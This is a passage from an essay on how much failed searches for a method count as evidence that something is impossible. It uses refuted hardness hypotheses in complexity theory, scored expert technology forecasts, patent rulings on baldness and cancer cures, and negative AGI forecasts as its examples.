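Adding searchers strengthens the evidence less when they all have the same training. Suppose twenty teams each have a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing method. If their chances are independent, the probability that they all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so d, the probability that at least one finds it, is 0.88. Now suppose the teams share the same training, and there is a 30 per cent chance that any existing method is of a kind none of them would think of. Then d is only 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.61. If we start from even odds, the failure of all twenty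 teams raises the probability that no method exists to 0.72. However many teams with the same training we add, that probability cannot rise above 0.77.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a similar problem for scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated every rival they can think of. Stanford argued from history that they have repeatedly failed to think of the theories their successors would adopt, which he calls unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for instance, thought that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs and form the offspring. He seems not to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

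His main examples come from small groups of nineteenth-century naturalists, and science now has far more people in it. But as the example of the twenty teams shows, more people help only if they differ in what they can think of.

Sometimes the whole search consists of one person trying to imagine how X could be done. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett warned philosophers against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. Someone who can't conceive how a brain could produce consciousness has made one short search with an unknown and probably low d, even if they feel they have seen that it is impossible.

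The formula also leaves something out. People often look for a proof that X is impossible as well as for a method, and that search may fail too. Let e be the probability that they would have found a proof of impossibility if X is impossible. The new probability is then

p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If e equals d, the two failures cancel and your original estimate doesn't change. Failure to find a method is strong evidence of impossibility only if methods are much easier to find than proofs of impossibility.

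### Hypotheses built on failed searches

Theoretical computer science is a good field for testing this, because its researchers state exactly what they think cannot be done, and because a great many answers came in the autumn of 2026.

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. Producing an algorithm that takes n² steps shows that a task needs at most that many, but showing that it needs at least n² steps requires ruling out every faster algorithm, and for most tasks nobody knows how. Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), that the field therefore relies on hardness hypotheses, unproved assumptions that no algorithm beats a certain bound.

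The best-known example is P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n⁵. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP are not in P.

The usual example is 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "x is true or y is true or z is false". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers found faster methods, and by August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables that is about 4 × 10¹¹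 steps, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that this exponential growth is unavoidable. More exactly, it is that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The record of 1.307ⁿ corresponds to c = 0.386, so the hypothesis leaves room for a smaller exponent, but not for one arbitrarily close to zero. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns k-SAT, where conditions can have up to k parts. It is that for every ε above zero, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If this is true, then when the conditions are long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every possible assignment.

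Some authors say openly that these hypotheses came from failed searches for faster methods. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, observes that more than fifty years of effort had barely improved on brute force for such problems, and calls it a reasonable conjecture that they really are this hard. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, trace an even bolder hypothesis to the fact that "all known" approaches to k-SAT run into the same limit. They list three approaches (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method), which is few given how many people have worked on the problem and for how long. Both sources argue from the lack of a known method, but they rightly call the conclusion a conjecture or a hypothesis.

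Two other hypotheses were about more modest tasks. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, puts one finger on the smallest of the rest and another on the largest. If the three numbers add up to too much, the upper finger moves down; if too little, the lower finger moves up. This takes about n moves for each number, so about n² in all. The hypothesis was that no algorithm solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

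The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of places in a network of n places, given the lengths of the direct roads between them. A classical algorithm takes each place in turn and checks, for every pair, whether going through that place shortens the trip. That is n checks for each of n² pairs, or n³ steps in total. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(3−ε) steps for any ε > 0.

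People also believed that n log n steps was the best possible for two common tasks, multiplying two n-digit numbers and computing the Fourier transform, which converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing the transform directly takes n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results in about n steps. Repeating the split gives log₂ n levels with about n steps at each. For a million samples, this reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million.

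### How the hypotheses fell

All of these hypotheses except P ≠ NP fell in October 2026.

| Task | Best time before | New time |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 1.307ⁿ | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) |
| 3SUM | n², less a small factor | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³, less a small factor | n^2.9995 |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^0.999…, and in November n (log n)^(1/2 + o(1)) |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers | n log n | n (log n)^0.999… |

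Here O hides a constant factor, and o(1) stands for an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The results on 3SUM and shortest paths are from *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it.

The algorithm depends on earlier work that showed how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem of deciding, for each link in a network, whether it is one side of a triangle. Researchers did this to argue that the triangle problem must be hard, since a fast method for it would also solve the other two. But once somebody finds a fast method for triangles, the same conversion works as an algorithm for 3SUM.

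In the version that matters, the network has two large groups of N points each and one small group of D points. For a point a in one large group and a point b in the other, we want to know how many points in the small group link to both. If we record the links in two tables of zeros and ones, X and Y, the answer for a and b is one entry of the matrix product XY. The product has N² entries, but we need only about N²/√D of them. Working these out one by one takes about N²√D steps. Computing the whole product takes at least N² steps, because every entry has to be written down. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

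The new algorithm starts from a method of multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier. Coppersmith's method repeatedly splits a product into smaller products, forming a tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. This saves enough work with Schönhage's identity because the wanted entries share so many branches.

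So the main ingredients were more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried this approach before "without success", using the better-known Coppersmith–Winograd identities and others. Those attempts failed because they used the wrong identities. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many people had come to see the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and that "the evidence seemed good". Matrix multiplication seemed useful only for finding all the entries of a product, so it was plausible that nothing could help with finding a scattered few.

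A 2019 result had given some warning. Earlier researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps if an algorithm can learn about its input only through questions that each involve three of the numbers. The 2019 result showed that about n log² n questions are enough if each can involve six numbers. It did not provide a faster algorithm, because working out which questions to ask could still take too long, but it showed that the earlier bound depended on an arbitrary restriction. No such result existed for k-SAT, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested that refuting the hypotheses about it might require other techniques.

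Within the month, on 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that uses other techniques and refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and with it the strong version, which implies it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time shown in the table and notes that the algorithm works for every fixed k and also counts the solutions. The exponent is no longer a fixed multiple of n, because the factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰.

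Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Computers have checked versions of both proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

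Two different AI systems found a method at nearly the same time, and people could then simplify it quickly, but this doesn't mean the method had been easy to find all along. Simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, and it helps a great deal to know that there is something to find. The speed of the later work shows that specialists could understand the result with the concepts they had, but not how likely they were to find it unaided.

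These refutations make almost no practical difference. Halving the number of steps for 3SUM would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, the length at which n^0.0008 equals 2, even ignoring constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm for k-SAT tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method used in today's practical solvers.

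An engineer who said in 2025 that nobody would ever solve large, worst-case 3-SAT problems has therefore lost an argument for that opinion but may still be right. The hypotheses were claims of mathematical impossibility about all sufficiently large inputs, and even a tiny improvement in the exponent was enough to refute them.

### A proved bound in place of a conjectured one

Computer scientists now have a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, not just a failed search for one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reported OpenAI's algorithms for the transform and for multiplication on 7 October in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026). He gives the new exponent of the logarithm as 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million samples, that exponent would save about one step in a trillion.

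This did not mean that n log n was very nearly right. On 24 November OpenAI published an algorithm that lowers the exponent of log n to about one half, and a proof that it can go no lower. For a million samples, √log₂ n is about 4.5, while log₂ n is 20. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes the lower bound as the greater surprise. The bound covers every circuit made of linear gates (gates that add multiples of earlier values), including circuits nobody has designed.

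People believed in the n log n bound because no one had found a faster method in sixty years. The new bound has been proved, so further failures to beat it would add no support. Anyone who still wants a faster transform has to use operations other than linear gates, much as someone who wants to trisect an angle has to put marks on the ruler.

### How the recorded forecasts did

What experts wrote beforehand matters because it is easy to say afterwards that they were overconfident. Gasarch drafted a post about two years before publishing it unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons for 3SUM, shortest paths and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence".

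He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, which he found more convincing. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He regretted having no such theorem for the other hypotheses. In terms of the formula, the theorem matters because it makes the searchers more varied. People who schedule airlines, design circuits or fold proteins have all worked on NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for any of those problems would have given one for 3-SAT. Gasarch estimated that only 15 to 20 problems were fully equivalent to 3SUM, and the people working on them were mostly specialists in algorithms.

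He now scores himself at one for four. His single success is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems, improving slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as solving NP-complete problems exactly. Many specialists had doubted this hardness hypothesis before OpenAI's proof came out on 6 October.

Ryan Williams, whose work includes the fastest earlier algorithm for shortest paths, published probabilities for a list of claims in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). The results of autumn 2026 settle at least four of those claims. The last column below shows the squared difference between his probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25 on each claim.

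| Claim | Williams's probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 25% | False | 0.06 |
| The strong hypothesis for checking, with the help of a hint, that there is no solution | 15% | False | 0.02 |
| Random choices help programs that have very little memory | 5% | False | 0.003 |

His average of 0.14 is respectable, but the same algorithm settled the first three rows, so they are closer to one test than to three. His 70 per cent for the Exponential Time Hypothesis also implies a modest estimate of d. Someone who moved from even odds to 70 per cent only because searches had failed would have to assume those searches had about a 57 per cent chance of finding a method if one existed.

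In 2016, Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions like the strong hypothesis "in the near future", though nobody could be completely confident that they were true. The hypothesis lasted ten more years, so he was probably right. He was less accurate about who would do the searching. In 2022 he wrote that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in and verify the details of his proofs. He now admits in Computational Complexity that he "failed to imagine" that within five years AI would find the proofs themselves. Misjudging the searchers is a different mistake from misjudging the problem. An estimate of d describes particular searchers with particular techniques, so a failure that was good evidence of what people would find in 2020 may be weak evidence of what a new kind of searcher will find.

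People have also been too optimistic about future methods. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, and finding ω was a central question about algorithms for more than half a century. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most 2.81, and by early 2026 others had lowered the bound to just under 2.372. Many computer scientists expected ω to turn out to be 2. Aaronson recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in this, but he doubted it because he saw no strong argument either way. OpenAI has now proved that ω is exactly 9/4. The optimists had watched the bound fall for decades and concluded that some future method would bring it down to 2, but the proof rules out any such method.

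These cases do not show that most hardness hypotheses are false. A hardness hypothesis is usually much easier to refute than to prove, because a refutation needs only one algorithm, while a proof needs an argument about all algorithms. A powerful new searcher will therefore tend to refute false hypotheses before it proves true ones, so an early count overstates the share that are false.

### What is still open

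Computational Complexity points out that the failure of the two exponential-time hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. For example, the strong hypothesis implied that no algorithm can find the smallest number of single-letter edits that turns one string into another in much less than n² steps. Newspapers had reported that a faster algorithm was impossible, without mentioning that this depended on the hypothesis. The hypothesis no longer gives a reason to think so, but its failure doesn't provide a faster algorithm. The travelling salesman problem also still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. The new k-SAT algorithm doesn't help with it, because rewriting it as 3-SAT requires too many extra variables.

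The same goes for problems that researchers had called hard because 3SUM was. Nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can tell in far fewer than n² steps if any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. Alman and Vassilevska Williams regard the episode as a success, since "the hypotheses were made to be tested" and conversions between problems have turned one new algorithm into dozens. They are right about the conversions, which also helped researchers identify exactly which obstacle to attack. But the conversions no longer give us a reason to think that the problem about points on a line is hard.

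Researchers are already proposing replacements for the old hypotheses. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps and shortest paths about n^2.5, "at least until AI gives" something better. For 3-SAT, he suggests that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm finishes in 2^(n^c) steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest limiting the old hypotheses to algorithms that avoid algebraic tricks, or assuming that the triangle problem is still hard when all three groups of points are about the same size. These claims are weaker than the old ones, so they are more likely to be true. But the evidence for them is again that nobody has found a faster method, and Gasarch seems to have chosen 1.5 and 2.5 mainly because they are round numbers.

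Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP since 2002, but we can't yet check their answers because the problem is still unsolved. In the first poll, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P ≠ NP, 9 thought that P = NP, and most of the others gave no opinion. In 2019, 88 per cent chose P ≠ NP and 12 per cent P = NP. Among people who took a side, the share who believed P ≠ NP rose only from 87 to 88 per cent, even though seventeen more years had passed without anyone finding an algorithm that would prove P = NP. Such a small change is reasonable if researchers had already exhausted the usual methods before 2002.

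The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis should have some effect on these opinions, because P = NP would imply that the hypothesis is false. In 2019 Williams gave P = NP a probability of 20 per cent and the hypothesis 70 per cent, which left 10 per cent for both being false. If he had learned only that the hypothesis was false, he would have had to raise his probability for P = NP to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67 per cent, to be consistent. But the new algorithm is only barely faster than exponential, which is what one might see if P = NP were also false. It may therefore be better to conclude that 10 per cent was too low for that case.

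In a later case, by contrast, a search failed because there was nothing to find. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas are the same except for some minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant by adding and multiplying, and the new theorem is that there are none for the permanent. For nearly fifty years, the evidence for this had been that people had looked for a fast way and failed to find one.

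Experts have drawn different conclusions from this. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives up on predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. That is a belief about what a search can find, and AI's failure to settle the question so far does little to support it. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given before the October release. Suppose that is a fair guide to d, the chance that a search finds a method if one exists. Then the system's failure to find a method for some task should raise a person's confidence that none exists from 50 per cent to 53 per cent at most, and by less if the system was also looking for a proof that no method exists.

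## How often are experts wrong when they call something impossible?

Someone who can't judge how thorough a failed search was can use the base rate instead, which is the share of similar claims of impossibility that turned out to be wrong. Defenders of the argument from unknown future methods often say that this share is high. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, Cortese writes that most of the things people called technologically impossible "have nonetheless come into being". He thinks we might as well "consider it a statistical law", but he gives no statistics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes a milder claim, also without figures, that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago.

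The best-known version is Clarke's first law, from *Profiles of the Future* (1962). It says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. Clarke defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. That covers most distinguished physicists, so the law is close to a claim about distinguished scientists in general.

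Part of the contrast in Clarke's law comes from how the two kinds of claim are tested. If a scientist says that X is possible and gives no date, only a proof that X can't be done could show that the claim was wrong, because X may always arrive later. If the scientist says that X is impossible, one success shows that the claim was wrong. So even if scientists were guessing, someone who judged their claims by events would find that claims of possibility almost never fail and that claims of impossibility sometimes do.

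### Why lists of errors have no denominator

The usual evidence for Cortese's and Clarke's views is a list of famous mistakes, such as Newcomb's on flight and Rutherford's on atomic energy. These lists leave out the correct verdicts, which people have less reason to remember. Suppose experts declare 1,000 things impossible and are wrong about 20 of them. If later writers remember half of the errors but only one in a hundred of the correct verdicts, they will remember 10 errors and about 10 correct verdicts, so an error rate of 2 per cent will look like about 50 per cent.

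There is also an opposite bias, which makes experts look more accurate than they are. A verdict that something will never happen can never be finally confirmed, so a count made today includes among the correct verdicts some that somebody will later refute. A count made in 1990 would have included everyone who applied Abbe's limit on microscope resolution too broadly.

The error rate depends on how we count verdicts. "Perpetual motion is impossible" is one verdict if we count tasks, but thousands if we count every machine an examiner has rejected. Suppose a historian has ten mistaken verdicts about ten different tasks, and the one correct verdict on perpetual motion, which examiners applied to 1,000 machines. The error rate is 91 per cent if we count tasks and 1 per cent if we count each machine separately. Neither is the true rate, and which one is useful depends on whether the claim at hand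 is more like the ten tasks or more like another perpetual motion machine.

In 1977, Isaac Asimov added a corollary to Clarke's law. He wrote that if the general public rallies with great fervour round an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists reject, then the scientists are probably right after all. Asimov gave no figures, but he was right to look for a narrower class of cases.

### What scored forecasts show

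Cortese's second claim is that most of the feats people said were possible have also come about. This one is easier to check because several researchers have scored old forecasts.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked a panel of eight to rate the list. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communications did much better, with about 80 per cent correct. The failures included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the book containing the list, thought Albright's method reasonable and saw little point in repeating his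 work. Albright concludes that forecasters should look for technologies in which falling costs and growing capabilities have long reinforced each other.

A list of predictions on a single subject gives a worse result. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They mark 27 as too optimistic and leave the other four open. The list has its own selection problem, and eight of the predictions come from the head of Tesla. But it shows how optimists have been wrong, while the usual lists show only the mistakes of pessimists. They also checked the table of future inventions in Clarke's book. By 2020 there was still no fusion power, weather control or colony on another planet, and two of the four forecasts they consider reasonably accurate came true far behind schedule.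 Clarke did not expect machines to surpass human intelligence until 2080, which now looks late.

The closest thing to an estimate of how often such verdicts are wrong is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change.

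If Clarke's law held for forecasts in general, the predictions of no change should have done much worse. However, predicting that gas lighting will remain popular isn't the same as calling electric lighting impossible, so Wise's result is only indirect evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how many verdicts of impossibility were wrong in a representative sample, so we can only guess whether most of them were.

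A more recent study shows how much the answer can depend on the field. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be settled. The participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent.

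The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Adjusting all their forecasts to be more optimistic would therefore have improved those about AI but made those about climate technology worse.

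Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule works well over short periods, but that doesn't support claims that something can never be done. If a technology arrives in the fiftieth year, a person who predicts every January that it won't arrive that year will be right 49 times out of 50, even though a prediction that it would never arrive would be wrong.

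### Patent examiners and the baldness cure

Patent examiners decide which inventions cannot work, whether or not those inventions ever become famous. *Patently Impossible* (Seymore, 2011) describes how they do this in the United States. The law allows patents only for useful inventions, and the courts hold that an invention that can't do what its inventor claims isn't useful. An examiner with doubts asks whether a person of ordinary skill in the field would have reason to disbelieve the application. The examiner must start by presuming that the applicant is telling the truth, and needs evidence to reject the claim. The applicant can then reply with data or sworn statements from experts.

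The US patent office usually doesn't ask applicants to have built their inventions, but it asks for a working model of a perpetual motion machine. Joseph Newman applied for a patent on one in 1979. The National Bureau of Standards tested his machine and reported in 1986 that its efficiency never came near 100 per cent.

Seymore sorts inventions that look impossible into those that conflict with known science, those that are pseudoscience, and those that nobody can make yet but somebody may make later. His example of a conflict with known science is alchemy, the attempt to turn cheap metals into gold. The example is unfortunate because, although nobody can do this by chemistry, collisions of lead nuclei at CERN have produced gold, if only some trillionths of a gram. Seymore does note that he is classifying the invention and not the problem it is meant to solve, so a chemical method of making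 gold can be impossible even though another method works.

He argues that examiners and judges are too quick to put an invention in one of the first two groups, and his main illustration is baldness. In 1940 a court upheld the rejection of a paste of bone marrow, clover oil and alcohol meant to regrow hair. The judges compared it to the many hundreds of concoctions sold "to a credulous public since the beginning of recorded history". In 1969 the same court turned down an ointment containing an extract of the jaborandi plant, applied with an electric current, for much the same reason, although medical writers had reported since the 1890s that a compound in jaborandi could stimulate hair growth. Ten years later the drug company Upjohn received a patent for growing hair with minoxidil, a drug for high blood pressure that had made hair grow on patients' cheeks and foreheads. Hundreds of patents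 followed. In 1999 a federal appeals court finally stated that treating baldness is not "an inherently unbelievable undertaking".

Cancer treatments had a similar history. In 1963 the patent court upheld the rejection of a patent application for a serum extracted from tumours, calling the claim incredible given what was known. Doctors had been using drugs to bring about remissions in childhood leukaemia since the late 1940s, but the court did not accept until 1980 that treating a specific cancer was a believable aim. Applicants still had to supply results from human patients until 1995, when the courts dropped that requirement and accepted tests on animals.

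Seymore's claim that good inventions were probably rejected in those years is plausible, but his cases don't establish it. He gives no evidence that the bone-marrow paste grew hair or that the serum cured anyone, and minoxidil's success doesn't show that either worked. The judges may have been right about every application he describes and wrong only in their general claim that baldness can't be treated.

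The baldness decisions also show that an examiner can be right almost every time and still do harm. If one in 500 proposed baldness cures works, an examiner who rejects them all will be right 99.8 per cent of the time but will also reject the one that works. If scientists later accept that cure, its inventor usually can't get a patent by applying again, because American law bars a patent on anything the inventor disclosed in print more than a year before applying.

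In 1956 the patent court had ruled that "the mere fact that something has not previously been done" is not enough to reject an application, which in effect dismissed the argument from no known method. The baldness judges could have answered that a long record of failed attempts was better evidence. That record was a good reason for doubt, but they were wrong to rely on it instead of examining the particular treatment. Seymore would have examiners ask whether the application explains how to make and use the invention, with working examples if necessary, rather than whether the invention is believable. A fraud or a crank will find this test harder to meet than an inventor with a real but surprising result.

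### Can someone who can't predict the future set lower limits?

Another criticism doesn't require a base rate. In *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser describes conversations with leading scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then immediately told him with confidence that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser objects that these statements are inconsistent. If you know little about when a technology will come, you should spread your estimate in both directions, giving some weight to early dates as well as late ones.

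Suppose a technology has the same chance of arriving every year. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that it won't arrive within fifty years must then put that yearly chance at about one in 475. It takes a good deal of knowledge to justify so small a figure, even though "more than fifty years away" sounds like a modest claim.

Muehlhauser thinks the mistake feels like scientific caution. Asserting that AI won't come soon seems as sceptical as doubting that it will, but the assertion needs evidence just as much as the opposite prediction does. One reader suggested a less flattering explanation, that scientists look naively enthusiastic if they wrongly promise a technology but lose no prestige if they wrongly dismiss one.

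In the original version of his essay, Muehlhauser accused the scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could say that without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He conceded that he couldn't, because overconfident people are right less often than they expect to be, and he didn't know how often these scientists had been right. He withdrew the accusation and added a note explaining the correction, but he kept the charge of inconsistency, which doesn't depend on their record.

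That charge is correct against people who give very high probabilities, but it is weaker against those who give moderate ones. Someone who knows little about a particular technology can still know something about technologies in general. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely, and more than half of them had not appeared 33 years later. A scientist who knew only that could reasonably say that a technology that looked harder would probably take more than fifty years. To say so with 95 per cent confidence, the scientist would need to know something about the obstacles.

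Sometimes people do have that knowledge. One of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that we can be very confident that nobody will soon travel at close to the speed of light, because engineers know what it would take and what every practical source of propulsion can deliver. Muehlhauser borrows a distinction from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala between "grind", where many people make steady progress on known steps, and "insight", which requires a new idea. The moon landing was an example of grind, and five years beforehand informed people could see that it was a few years off. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A reader commenting on the essay thought a solution was far off, because even the easier problems around it looked hopeless. A proof produced with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026, fourteen years after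 that comment.

One remedy Muehlhauser suggests is to write down negative predictions with a probability attached and check them later. If enough scientists did this, their records would eventually supply the missing denominator, the total number of such predictions.

### Two denials about machines

The mathematician George Pólya wrote in 1954 that one can build a machine that draws deductive conclusions but "never" one that draws "[probabilistic] inferences". Muehlhauser quotes this at the head of his essay, and the bracketed word is his substitution. He says Judea Pearl refuted Pólya 34 years later with a book that launched a revolution in how computers reason with probabilities.

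This refutation of Pólya may be too easy. Bayes' theorem is arithmetic, and any computer of 1954 could have applied it to numbers typed in by a person. *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, which Pólya published that year, is about how a mathematician judges, before there is a proof, that a conjecture is probably true or an approach looks promising. He may well have meant that no machine would make such judgments. If so, Pearl's work did not refute his claim, but AI systems had done so by 2026. The systems that found the algorithms against the hardness hypotheses could not have tried every possible approach, so they must have had some way of telling which ones were worth pursuing. Pólya sensibly hedged his claim with "I think", but he had no argument that covered all machines.

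Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a much more careful negative forecast. They wrote their 2023 paper for a competition about the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost ($25 an hour) or less. They call this transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). The judges' estimates ran from about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 0.4 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

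| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots become widespread | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't stop it | 70% |
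| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't stop it | 95% |

They think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so they aren't calling it impossible. They also warn that a person who wants to prove that a technology won't happen must rule out every version of it, "including those you have not yet imagined". They agree with the judges that high confidence is imprudent when predicting uninvented technology, yet they are 99.6 per cent confident that this one won't arrive in twenty years. Muehlhauser objected to this combination. They would reply that they have examined the obstacles one at a time, so their forecast depends on how good the ten probabilities are. As they admit, a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. Even if every step had an 80 per cent chance, the result would be only 11 per cent.

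Some of the evidence Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave in 2023 now looks weak. They argued that AI lacked something fundamental, partly because companies had spent billions on self-driving cars without reaching human-level performance. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars are still unfinished, and Waymo has paused its driverless rides on freeways. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it "not obvious" that AI drivers would match human cost and quality even by 2043, and on safety AI drivers already appear to do better than humans. They did add in a footnote that commercial success within the decade wouldn't surprise them.

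Forecasts have moved even further. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, revised its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company will probably have systems in 2027 that can replace even the best human AI researchers. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

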